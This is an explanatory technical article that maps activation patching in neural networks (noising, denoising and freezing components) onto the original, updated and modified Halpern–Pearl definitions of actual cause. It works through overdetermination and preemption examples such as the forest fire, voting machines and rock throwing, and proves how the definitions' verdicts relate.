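# Noising, denoising and the Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual cause

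## What do noising and denoising change in a network?

Activation patching is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies the value of an internal part from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In *noising*, the researcher copies the value from a run without the behaviour into a run that has it. In *denoising*, the researcher copies the value from a run with the behaviour into a run without it, and checks whether this restores the behaviour. Both are causal experiments, and what such experiments can establish is the subject of an older body of theory. This theory includes an influential family of definitions of "actual cause" by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published the first in 2001. A Halpern–Pearl test also changes one variable while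 others stay fixed, but networks with redundant parts show why this similarity alone doesn't make every patching experiment a Halpern–Pearl test.

Two parts of a network, A and B, may each be enough on their own for the right answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) treat this case as an OR gate, in which a third part, C, is on whenever A or B is on, and only C feeds the output. Here, 1 is the value a part has in the run with the right answer (the clean run), and 0 is its value in the run without it (the corrupted run).

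| Run | A | B | C | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Clean, with B noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Noising either A or B alone doesn't change the answer, because the other still has its clean value. Denoising either one restores the answer. Someone who ran only the noising experiments would therefore rule out both A and B, while someone who ran only the denoising experiments would attribute the whole answer to each of them.

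The puzzle is older than neural networks. In an example from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), a forest burns down after lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a lit match. Either one alone would have been enough. The law's "but-for" test counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. By that test, neither the lightning nor the match caused the fire, which is hard to accept. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

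It is unclear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs in trained networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes one way it could arise: two neurons each push a third close to its ceiling, so removing either one barely lowers the third. Mueller also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, where the contributions of several components more often add up than saturate. Researchers had, however, found backup attention heads, which become active only when the usual head fails. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the effect of denoising in a simplified one-block network. If each of n components carries enough of the difference between two prompts to flip the output, then patching any one of them flips it, with no condition on the other n − 1.

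### Two runs and an overwrite

A *component* is any part of the network whose value a researcher can overwrite. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) starts out as a vector, and each layer adds more vectors to it. Some of these come from attention heads, which move information between positions, and the rest come from MLPs, small sub-networks that process each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. A component can be the whole stream at one layer and position, a single head's output, or one neuron inside an MLP.

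Heimersheim and Nanda's example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the network should continue with "Rome". They pair it with "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Let the Colosseum prompt give the clean run and the Louvre prompt the corrupted run. Noising then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on "The Louvre is in" and save the value of every component of interest.
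2. Start a run on "The Colosseum is in". When the computation reaches the chosen component, say one layer's MLP output at the landmark's position, discard the value it has just produced and insert the saved Louvre value.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual from what they now receive.
4. Compare the output with that of the untouched Colosseum run. If "Paris" has overtaken "Rome", the patch has broken the behaviour.

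Denoising swaps the prompts. The value saved from the Colosseum run overwrites the corresponding value in the Louvre run, and the patch succeeds if "Rome" is the network's top output even though the prompt mentions the Louvre. In exploratory work, researchers usually repeat the procedure one component at a time across layers and positions.

The output of a patched run typically lies somewhere between those of the two untouched runs, so most studies report a degree of change. A common measure is the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it for denoising as

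(LD_patched − LD_corr) / (LD_clean − LD_corr),

which gives 0 when the patch achieves nothing and 1 when it restores the clean score in full. The Halpern–Pearl definitions need an effect that is either true or false, so the number has to become a statement. For this pair the natural one is "the logit of 'Rome' is higher than the logit of 'Paris'". The conversion costs information. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an all-or-nothing measure can make a real contributor look irrelevant, simply because its contribution alone does not cross the threshold.

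Zhang and Nanda compare two ways of corrupting a prompt: replacing its key tokens with similar ones, as in the Louvre pair, and adding random Gaussian noise to those tokens' vectors. They call the second method "Gaussian noising", but the experiments that use it run the network on the noisy input and then restore clean values, so in this report's terms they are denoising experiments.

The choice of prompt pair also determines which components patching can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead pick out components that register the language. Patching will not find a component that does the same thing for both prompts, however much the answer depends on it.

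### The forward pass as a causal model

Halpern and Pearl describe a situation with variables and *structural equations*. *Exogenous* variables get their values from outside the model, and a full setting of them is a *context*. Each *endogenous* variable gets its value from a structural equation, as a function of other variables. If the equations contain no loops, a context determines the value of every variable, because one can solve first for the endogenous variables that depend only on the context, then for those that also depend on the variables already solved, and so on.

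A neural network fits this description with almost no adjustment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes out a small example with two hidden layers:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

In this example only, X denotes the input, which is the context. The hidden activations H₁ and H₂ and the output Y are endogenous, and the layers' computations f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the structural equations. Nothing inside the network is random, so the same input always yields the same activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this a standard framing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the computation graph as the full causal graph by definition. Halpern assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. A network run on a computer meets this condition because the machine stores every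 activation in a fixed number of bits.

A researcher studying a neural network can read the causal model's equations off the code and the weights, whereas an economist or an epidemiologist has to argue for theirs. The researcher can also intervene on any variable exactly, but still has to choose how coarsely to divide the network into variables and where to draw its boundary. If the researcher treats the prompt as exogenous, the word "Colosseum" cannot be a cause unless someone adds a variable for it, because the Halpern–Pearl definitions allow only endogenous variables to be causes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) instead includes the inputs among the model's variables and treats running a prompt as an intervention on them. For questions about internal components, the two conventions lead to the same runs of the network.

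In this framework an overwrite is an intervention. Setting a variable to a value means deleting its equation and putting a constant in its place, while every other equation stays as it was. Overwriting H₁ with a saved value h turns the example into

H₁ = h, H₂ = f₂(h), Y = f₃(f₂(h)).

The input no longer influences Y, because in this network all its influence passes through H₁. In a transformer, all influence rarely passes through one component. Overwriting one attention head leaves information from the original prompt in the other heads and the residual stream, so the rest of the forward pass uses information from both runs.

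### Noising and denoising as formulas

The following notation covers both experiments. The network M stays the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out.

- u_clean is the context of the clean run, here "The Colosseum is in", and u_corr is the context of the corrupted run, "The Louvre is in".
- X is the component under test, or a set of components that the researcher overwrites together.
- x_clean and x_corr are the values that X takes in the two untouched runs. Since the answer to be explained is the one in the clean run, "actual value" will mean the clean-run value unless stated otherwise.
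- φ is the behaviour to be explained, here "the logit of 'Rome' is higher than the logit of 'Paris'", and ¬φ is its negation.
- [X←x]φ means that φ would hold if X were set to x. The notation is Halpern's. Such a formula is true or false only relative to a context.

A usable prompt pair satisfies two conditions before any patching starts: φ is true in u_clean and false in u_corr. The translation of each experiment then follows from its procedure. Noising runs the network in u_clean, replaces the equation for X with the constant x_corr, and succeeds if the behaviour disappears. Denoising runs it in u_corr, replaces the same equation with x_clean, and succeeds if the behaviour appears. So:

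**Noising** tests whether [X←x_corr]¬φ is true in u_clean.

**Denoising** tests whether [X←x_clean]φ is true in u_corr.

Because the network is deterministic and φ is either true or false, a failed test is also informative. If noising does not break the behaviour, then [X←x_corr]φ is true in u_clean. Copying a value back into the run it came from changes nothing, because the equation would have produced that value anyway. A component that has the same value on both prompts (x_clean = x_corr) must therefore fail both tests.

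In the OR gate, [A←0]¬φ is false in u_clean, while [A←1]φ is true in u_corr. There is no contradiction between these results. They concern different contexts, and B is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not mirror images, and the formulas show where the asymmetry sits: swapping the direction changes the inserted value, the outcome that counts as success, and also the background against which the component acts. (The usual labels, "necessary" for noising and "sufficient" for denoising, leave that background unstated.)

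Geiger and colleagues use a more general term, the *interchange intervention*, in which a network processes a "base" input while some of its variables take the values they would have had under a "source" input. In noising, the clean prompt is the base and the corrupted prompt is the source, and denoising reverses them. The paper also gives the definitions of direct and indirect effects from mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of a cause's influence passes through a given intermediate variable. When the prompt changes from clean to corrupted, the indirect effect through X is the output of the noising run minus that of the clean run. The direct effect, which bypasses X, is the output of the denoising run minus that of the clean run, because the denoising run processes the corrupted prompt with X kept at its clean value. Denoising studies usually compare the denoising run with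 the corrupted run instead. So if a denoising patch restores the clean output exactly, changing the prompt has no direct effect.

### Frozen and recomputed components

The components that the researcher leaves alone appear in neither formula, but they still follow their equations. Among them, the *descendants* of X, whose values can respond to a change in X, compute new values. The rest keep the values they had in the untouched run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) states that in denoising, the network recomputes every activation from the corrupted input, except the patched ones. A descendant's value then depends on both the corrupted prompt and the clean patched activations, and may differ from its value in either original run.

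A researcher can prevent this by *freezing* a component, which means also overwriting it with a chosen value so that it cannot respond to the change in X. Freezing W at its clean value during a noising experiment tests whether [X←x_corr, W←w_clean]¬φ holds in u_clean.

The difference can decide the result. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where A affects the output directly and B amplifies the signal it receives from A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is A + B, B copies A, and A is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. The clean logit difference is 4, so φ holds. If we noise A and recompute B, the logit difference is −1 − 1 = −2, so φ fails. If we noise A but freeze B at 2, it is −1 + 2 = 1, so φ still holds. Both interventions set A to −1, but in u_clean [A←−1]¬φ is true and [A←−1, B←2]¬φ is false.

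Descriptions of patching do not always make clear which of the two they refer to. *HydraHead* (2026) describes activation patching as replacing a head's clean value with its corrupted one "while all other components remain at their clean values", and says this measures the head's direct effect on the output. Taken literally, that is noising with everything else frozen. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a default procedure in which a patch affects all later components, so the result also includes effects that reach the output through them.

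Other experiments freeze parts of the network on purpose. Path patching tests the connection between a sender and a receiver. In the version that Geiger and colleagues formalise, the researcher first computes the value the receiver would have if the sender took its value from the other prompt while certain components between them stayed frozen. The researcher then inserts only that receiver value into an otherwise ordinary run. Simpler versions freeze nothing. Freezing can also show which route an effect takes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) swapped a network's whole internal state at one point while holding fixed the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The patch kept 0.90 of its effect, so most of the influence travelled by routes other than changes in those weights.

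If a component is not a descendant of X, freezing it at its value in the current run changes nothing, because it would have kept that value anyway. But freezing it at its value from the other run amounts to a second patch.

### One run on one prompt

Halpern distinguishes *type* causation, which concerns general regularities such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from *actual* causation, which concerns particular events, such as one man's thirty years of smoking giving him cancer last year. The Halpern–Pearl definitions cover only actual causation. Applied to a network, they define which component values caused a particular output in one forward pass on one prompt. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the 2015 version of the definition to single predictions in this way.

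Most patching studies instead report results over many inputs. Zhang and Nanda averaged their experiments on one language task over 500 prompts. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applied noising and denoising to every block of a network that processes galaxy data. In the corrupted run, each galaxy kept its own brightness measurements but received another galaxy's image. R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, fell from 0.931 in the clean run to −0.127 in the corrupted one. For each block, the study computed what fraction of that gap noising removed and what fraction denoising restored. The two fractions agreed for block 1 and differed for later blocks.

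R² is defined over the whole test set, so it can't be computed for a single galaxy. An average can also hide differences between individual cases. If denoising a component fully restores the answer on half the prompts and has no effect on the other half, its mean recovery is 0.5, even though it didn't partially restore the answer on any prompt. A claim about actual causes requires evaluating the formulas prompt by prompt.

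## What do the three Halpern–Pearl definitions let a witness hold fixed?

In the notation for patching, X = x is a *but-for cause* of φ in a context u if X = x and φ are both true in u, and X has some other possible value x′ for which [X←x′]¬φ is true in u. This test holds no other variables fixed, so every descendant of X can respond.

The but-for test is too strict. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, dates the recognition of this to a 1925 law-review article. Besides overdetermination, the test fails in cases of preemption, as when a stone breaks a bottle that a second stone would otherwise have broken a moment later. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that X is a cause of an effect if a chain of events links them and each event is a but-for cause of the next. This handles some cases with a backup cause, but not the forest fire. No matter how many steps are added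 between the lightning and the fire, the last one fails the but-for test, because the match would have started the fire anyway. Lewis's proposal also counts some events as causes when they aren't. If throwing a stone at a window prompts a bystander to block it, the throw would count as a cause of the window staying intact.

Halpern and Pearl (2001) still relied on dependence, but looked for it in an altered situation. The fire doesn't actually depend on the lightning, but it would if nobody had dropped the match. Their approach therefore lets us hold some other variables fixed and then check whether changing X makes φ false. Without limits on what we can hold fixed, almost anything would count as a cause. The original (2001), updated (2005) and modified (2015) definitions set different limits.

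### The clauses that all three share

In Halpern's presentation, each definition has three clauses. X may be a single variable or a set of variables, in which case x lists their values. X = x is an actual cause of φ in u if:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in u.
- **AC2.** φ depends on X, in a sense that differs between the versions.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

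AC1 restricts causes and effects to things that happened. In a network, the causes of φ must therefore be values from a run in which φ is true. The corrupted run cannot contain an actual cause of φ, because φ is false there.

AC3 removes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause of the fire. Since AC3 refers to AC2, each version of the definition has its own standard of minimality.

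Halpern (2018) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that defining causes by means of a causal model is not circular, because structural equations express only the effects of interventions. The equations determine what would happen if someone prevented the lightning, but identifying what caused a particular fire requires a further definition.

### The original definition

The original version of AC2 has two parts, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. Both divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. Hitchcock suggests thinking of Z as the causal process that leads from X to the effect, and of W as the variables outside that process.

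**AC2(a).** For some such division, some alternative value x′ and some setting w of W, the formula [X←x′, W←w]¬φ is true in u.

AC2(a) is the but-for test with the variables in W held fixed at the values w. The triple (W, w, x′) is the *witness*. The values w can be any that the variables in W can take, not only their actual values. If W is empty, AC2(a) is the plain but-for test.

On its own, AC2(a) lets in far too much. Add to the forest fire a variable for the colour of the arsonist's hat, which influences nothing. Freeze both the lightning and the match at 0, change the hat, and there is no fire. AC2(a) is satisfied, although the frozen variables did all the work. The sufficiency part excludes such cases:

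**AC2(b).** For every subset Z′ of Z, the formula [X←x, W←w, Z′←z]φ is true in u, where z gives the actual values of the variables in Z′.

So with W still frozen at w, returning X to its actual value must be enough to make φ true. The hat fails this condition because, without lightning or a match, there is no fire whatever the hat's colour.

The subsets Z′ are there because freezing W at non-actual values can disturb the process that runs from X to φ. Halpern illustrates this with two people who both vote for a measure that needs one vote to pass. A machine adds up the votes, V₁ and V₂, so its total M is 2. To show that V₁ = 1 is a cause, freeze V₂ at 0:

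1. With V₁ changed to 0, M is 0 and the measure fails, so AC2(a) holds.
2. With V₁ back at 1, M is 1 and the measure passes.
3. With V₁ at 1 and M also put back to its actual value of 2, the measure still passes. (The remaining subsets only put the outcome itself back to "passes".) So AC2(b) holds.

The freeze changed M, a variable on the path from the vote to the result, from 2 to 1. AC2(b) allows this as long as the result stays the same no matter which variables in Z are reset to their actual values.

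### The updated definition

In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl published a case in which, under the original definition, loading a gun that nobody fires is a cause of a death from another gun. Halpern and Pearl responded in 2005 by keeping AC2(a) and strengthening AC2(b):

**AC2(bᵘ).** For every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, the formula [X←x, W′←w, Z′←z]φ is true in u.

Variables in W that are left out of W′ follow their equations again. The actual value of X must therefore be enough for φ whether all, some or none of the variables in W are frozen. If W has k variables and Z has m besides X, the original clause covers 2ᵐ interventions and the updated one covers 2ᵏ⁺ᵐ. If k and m are both 10, the original clause covers 1,024 interventions and the updated one covers 1,048,576.

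Hitchcock argues that the change was unnecessary because the original definition gives the right answer about the gun once the model contains one more variable.

AC2(a) is the same in both versions, so under either one a witness may hold variables fixed at their actual values or at non-actual ones.

### The modified definition

Halpern's 2015 version makes actual values compulsory:

**AC2(aᵐ).** For some set W of variables and some alternative value x′, the formula [X←x′, W←w]¬φ is true in u, where w gives the actual values of W.

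There is no sufficiency clause, because sufficiency now follows from AC1. To check AC2(bᵘ) for such a witness, one would set X to x, some of W to w and some of Z to z, and see whether φ holds. The variables already have these values in u, so setting them changes nothing, just as copying a clean value back into the clean run changes nothing. AC1 guarantees that φ is true in the actual situation, so φ still holds. A sufficiency clause adds a requirement only if the witness contains a non-actual value.

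Freezing a variable at its actual value can still matter for the necessity part, but only if the variable would otherwise have changed when X changed. So under the modified definition, only freezing descendants of X can help show that X is a cause.

| Version | Values at which W may be frozen | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any possible values | With all of W frozen |
| Updated (2005) | Any possible values | With every subset of W frozen |
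| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | None needed |

### The forest fire under each definition

Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, MD be 1 if the arsonist drops the match, and FF be 1 if the forest burns. In the context to be explained, L and MD are both 1. Halpern compares two models, which differ only in the equation for FF.

In the *conjunctive* model, the fire needs both sources, so FF = min(L, MD). Setting either L or MD to 0 prevents the fire, so each is a but-for cause and a cause under all three definitions. The pair is not a further cause, because AC3 excludes any set with a member that satisfies the other clauses on its own.

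In the *disjunctive* model, either source is enough: FF = max(L, MD). This is the OR gate again, and neither source is a but-for cause. For the original and updated definitions, take the witness that freezes MD at 0 and changes L to 0:

- [L←0, MD←0](FF = 0) is true, so AC2(a) holds.
- [L←1, MD←0](FF = 1) is true, so AC2(b) holds. (The only other variable in Z is FF, and putting it back to 1 changes nothing.)
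- [L←1](FF = 1) is also true, with MD left to its equation, so AC2(bᵘ) holds.

L = 1 is therefore a cause of the fire under both definitions. MD = 1 is also a cause under both, by the same argument with L and MD swapped.

The modified definition does not allow this witness, because the actual value of MD is 1. Freezing MD at 1 keeps the fire going, and freezing FF at 1 does not help, so L = 1 is not a cause. By the same reasoning, neither is MD = 1. The two together are a cause, because setting both to 0 prevents the fire with nothing frozen, and the pair is minimal because neither is a cause alone. Halpern calls each member *part of a cause*.

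| Model | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | L = 1; MD = 1 | L = 1; MD = 1 | L = 1; MD = 1 |
| Disjunctive | L = 1; MD = 1 | L = 1; MD = 1 | Only the pair |

All three verdicts in the disjunctive case rest on the same intervention, which sets L and MD to 0, but the definitions classify the match differently. In the original and updated versions, the match is part of the background held fixed when testing whether the lightning makes a difference. In the modified version, it is part of the cause, together with the lightning.

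Halpern sees merit in each result. People tend to call the lightning a cause without qualification, but only the modified definition distinguishes between the two fires, which have different causal structures.

Under the modified definition, the sets that count as causes grow with redundancy. Fang (2018), in *The HP Definition of Actual Causality*, considers an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Every voter is a cause of the victory under the original and updated definitions. Under the modified definition, each cause is a group of six voters, the smallest number whose defection would reverse the result, and there are 462 such groups.

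Under the original and updated definitions, each of the winner's voters is a cause of the victory whether the vote is 6–5 or 11–0. Hana Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility* distinguishes the two cases. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the variable. A voter for the winner has degree 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. In the disjunctive fire, the lightning and the match each have degree 1/2.

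### How the verdicts are related

Halpern proves two results that connect the definitions. Proposition 2.2 covers the simplest case, showing that **a but-for cause is a cause under all three**. When the witness has W empty, AC2(a) and AC2(aᵐ) both reduce to the but-for test, which X passes by assumption. The sufficiency clauses then involve only actual values, so they hold for the reason given above. AC3 holds because X is a single variable.

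Theorem 2.3 covers causes that are sets. **If X = x is part of a cause under the modified definition, then X = x is by itself a cause under the original and updated definitions.** The lightning is an example. The proof makes the other members of the cause part of the witness.

1. Suppose that X₁, …, Xₙ together are a cause under the modified definition. Changing all of them to new values removes φ while some set W stays frozen at its actual values.
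2. To show that X₁ alone is a cause under the updated definition, use a witness that freezes W at its actual values and X₂, …, Xₙ at their *new* values. Changing X₁ now amounts to the intervention in step 1, so AC2(a) holds.
3. Suppose that AC2(bᵘ) failed. Then φ would be false in some situation where X₁ has its actual value, some of X₂, …, Xₙ have their new values, and any other frozen variables have their actual ones.
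4. If none of X₂, …, Xₙ had a new value in that situation, every intervention would use an actual value, and φ would be true.
5. If some of them did, then changing those variables alone, with the rest of the frozen variables at actual values, would remove φ. A smaller set would satisfy AC2(aᵐ), and the original set would not have been minimal.
6. Both possibilities contradict the assumptions, so AC2(bᵘ) holds. AC2(b) is weaker, so it holds too.

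The words "by itself" matter for the updated definition because some causes under it are sets of variables. The proof establishes the result for the single variable, and both Fang and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) state the theorem in this strong form. Both also state that part of a cause under the updated definition is a cause under the original one. Under the original definition, every cause is a single variable.

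The converse implications do not hold. In one of Fang's examples, all three definitions give different results. A person casts a vote (A = 1) and two scanners record it (B = A, C = A). D is 1 if both scanners show a vote, and E is 1 if scanner B shows a vote that nobody cast. The candidate wins if A, D or E is 1. In the actual situation, E is 0 and everything else is 1.

- Under the original definition, B = 1 is a cause of the win. Freeze A at 0 and C at 1, and the win depends on B.
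- Under the updated definition, B = 1 alone is not a cause. One must also be able to drop the freeze on C. C then copies A and falls to 0, so D is 0 as well. With E at its actual value of 0, the candidate loses although B is 1. B and C together, however, are a cause, with A frozen at 0 as the witness.
- Under the modified definition, B and C are not even parts of a cause. A stays at 1 whatever happens to the scanners, and that secures the win.

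Non-actual values also matter when a variable has more than two possible values. In an example of Halpern's, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. Suppose it takes at least 80 kilograms to kill them. The larger company is then a but-for cause, and under the modified definition it is the only cause, since its 100 kilograms kill the fish whatever the other company does. Under the original and updated definitions, a witness can hold the larger company at, say, 50 kilograms. The fish then die if the smaller company dumps its 60 and survive if it dumps none, so the smaller company is a cause too. But this witness exists only if the model allows the larger company to dump 50 kilograms. If the larger company could dump only 100 kilograms or nothing, the smaller one would not be a cause under any of the three definitions.

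Rosenberg and Glymour criticize the modified definition in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name. They describe a gang leader who orders an obedient follower to join in a shooting. Both fire at once, and either shot would have killed. If the leader had not acted, the follower would not have either, so the leader's action is a but-for cause. Under the modified definition, the follower's shot is neither a cause nor part of one, because AC3 excludes every set that contains the leader's action and something else. Under the original and updated definitions, the follower's shot is a cause because the death depends on it when the leader's action is held at 0.

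Rosenberg and Glymour call the modified definition's verdict morally intolerable, but they accept it for machines. If one part is stuck and makes a second part stick too, replacing the first is the right repair. A network can have this structure when a later component copies an earlier one and either is enough for the output. The modified definition's verdict is useful for finding the earliest place to intervene, but not for listing every component that carried the answer, because it leaves one out.

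Halpern does not claim he can prove that any definition is the right one, and judges definitions by how well they handle examples. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that intuitions about examples are often subjective. Beckers starts instead from the idea that claims about actual causes are useful for communicating and learning a causal model, and arrives at a rival definition based on dependence in a simplified version of the model.

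### Earlier tests that used actual values

The restriction to actual values is older than the 2015 definition. Halpern and Pearl based their 2001 paper on the *causal beam*, a construction Pearl published in 1998. In Halpern's rough summary, the causal beam definition made A an actual cause of B only if something like AC2(aᵐ) held. If B depended on A only when other variables were held at non-actual values, A was a *contributory cause*. The original and updated definitions dropped this distinction. The modified definition partly restores it, since some contributory causes become parts of causes.

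The voting machine was one of the cases that the causal beam definition got wrong. Either vote alone would have passed the measure, yet the definition counted neither as an actual or even a contributory cause. To show that the first vote matters, we have to set the second to 0, which changes the machine's total from 2 to 1. Halpern thinks it is too strict to require that changing a variable off the causal path leave every variable on the path unchanged, and that it is enough for the final outcome to stay the same.

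Hitchcock's 2001 paper *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* proposed a test that Halpern considers perhaps the closest in spirit to the modified definition. Under this test, X = x is a cause if, for at least one causal path from X to the effect, it passes the but-for test when every variable off that path is held at its actual value.

The restriction to one path at a time can miss a cause whose influence splits. Suppose that A switches on both B and C, and either of these is enough for D. Without A there is no D, so A is a but-for cause. But when we test the path through B, we hold C fixed at 1, so D stays on when A changes. The same happens on the path through C, where we hold B fixed at 1. A therefore fails the test on both paths. The modified definition avoids this because W can be any set of variables, including the empty one, and changing A removes D when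 nothing is held fixed.

Hitchcock also offered a weaker test, in which off-path variables may take any values in a *redundancy range*, meaning values that would leave everything on the path as it actually was, provided X keeps its actual value. In the example, C can be set to 0 because B and D would both still be 1. With C at 0, D depends on A through B, so A passes the test. Halpern accepts that this solves the problem, but notes that it brings the test closer to the original definition, because the off-path variables no longer have to keep their actual values.

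## What does noising show, and what does holding other components at clean values add?

Noising is the easier of the two patching experiments to match with these definitions, because it is a but-for test. It checks whether [X←x_corr]¬φ is true in u_clean, and the but-for condition has the same form, with x′ in place of x_corr. When X is a single component and the run succeeds, the verdict follows in four steps:

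1. In the untouched clean run, X = x_clean and φ are both true, so AC1 holds.
2. The network produces x_corr on the corrupted prompt, so x_corr is a possible value of X.
3. Setting X to x_corr makes φ false with nothing frozen. X = x_clean is therefore a but-for cause of φ, and its witness has W empty and x′ = x_corr.
4. By Proposition 2.2, a but-for cause is a cause under the original, updated and modified definitions.

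A single noising run that makes φ false shows that the component passes the but-for test on that prompt. Interpretability studies usually report a weaker result, the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues calculate as the fall in some output measure. If the measure is 1 when φ is true and 0 when φ is false, a run that makes φ false has an indirect effect of 1. But when the measure is the logit difference, a fall from 4 to 1 is an indirect effect of 3 even though φ is still true and the component has not passed the test.

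### What a failed run leaves open

If φ still holds after X is noised, the run shows only that X is not a but-for cause with x_corr as the alternative value. AC2 requires that φ fail for some alternative value and some set W, and the run tried only one value, with W empty.

The alternative value can matter even when nothing is frozen. In an example that Halpern takes from Brad Weslake, a lamp is on whenever at least two of three switches are in the same position, and each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. Suppose switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are at −1. Moving B to 0 turns the lamp off, because all three positions then differ, but moving B to 1 leaves it on, because B then matches A. B = −1 is therefore a but-for cause of the lamp being on, but someone whose corrupted run set B to 1 would miss it.

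Researchers face this choice whenever they decide what to overwrite a component with. Besides the value from a corrupted prompt, they often use zero (zero ablation) or an average over many prompts (mean ablation). Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. Take two prompts with opposite answers, and let a and a′ be the component's values on them. The "dose" of an inserted value v is

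λ = 2(midpoint − v) / (a′ − a),

where the midpoint is the average of a and a′. Leaving the clean value in place gives λ = 1, and noising gives λ = −1. Zero ablation can land almost anywhere. If a component is 5 on the clean prompt and 3 on the other, inserting 0 gives λ = −4, which moves the component two and a half times as far from its clean value as noising does. A component can therefore fail one of these tests and pass another on the same prompt.

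### Freezing at clean values

Freezing lets a researcher try other sets W. Noising X with W frozen at its clean values succeeds if

[X←x_corr, W←w_clean]¬φ

is true in u_clean. Because u_clean is the context to be explained, w_clean lists the actual values of W. The formula is then exactly AC2(aᵐ), the central clause of the modified definition, with x_corr as the alternative value. If X is a single component, AC3 excludes nothing: the only smaller set is the empty one, and freezing components at their clean values without changing anything else just reproduces the clean run. One success therefore makes X = x_clean a cause under the modified definition and, by Theorem 2.3, under the other two as well.

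The number of possible sets W is enormous, but most of them are redundant. Only the descendants of X matter, the components that the network computes from it directly or indirectly. Let D be the descendants of X that are in W. Freezing all of W gives the same run as freezing only D:

1. Consider the run in which X is at x_corr and D is frozen at clean values. List the components in the order in which the network computes them.
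2. Let N be any component other than X that is not a descendant of X. N cannot read from X or from a descendant of X, since N would then be a descendant too. It reads only from the prompt and from earlier non-descendants.
3. The prompt is the clean one. The first non-descendant in the list reads only from the prompt, so it has its clean value. The next reads only from the prompt and from components that have their clean values, so it does too, and so on down the list.
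4. Freezing N at its clean value replaces its equation with a constant that the equation already yields. No value in the run changes.

With d descendants, there are still up to 2ᵈ sets to try, and freezing more descendants is not always better. Some pass the damage on, like the amplifier B in the earlier example, where the logit difference was A + B and freezing B hid the effect of noising A. Others compensate for the damage, and freezing those reveals the effect. Because the definition requires only one W that works, a researcher may freeze the components that compensate and let the ones that pass the damage on respond.

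### The rock-throwing model

The standard example of a compensating descendant is a case of preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have shattered it. Halpern models the case with five variables: ST and BT (Suzy throws, Billy throws), SH and BH (Suzy's rock hits, Billy's rock hits the intact bottle) and BS (the bottle shatters). The equations are:

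- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise 0

Both throw in the clean run, and neither throws in the corrupted run. Every variable is 0 in the corrupted run, so noising a variable sets it to 0. The behaviour φ is BS = 1.

| Run | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
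| ST noised, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST and BT noised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising ST (Suzy's throw) alone doesn't prevent the bottle from shattering, because Billy's rock hits it when Suzy's doesn't. But BH (Billy's hit) is a descendant of ST through SH (Suzy's hit), and its actual value is 0. If BH is frozen at 0, noising ST leaves the bottle intact, so Suzy's throw is a cause under all three definitions. This second run includes a state that the equations never produce by themselves, in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses.

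No such freeze makes Billy's throw a cause under the modified definition. The only descendants of BT are BH and BS. BH is 0 whether or not Billy throws, and freezing BS at 1 just keeps φ true. SH stays at 1 throughout, so the bottle still shatters. Halpern shows that Billy's throw is not a cause under the other two definitions either, although denoising BT in the run where nobody throws would shatter the bottle.

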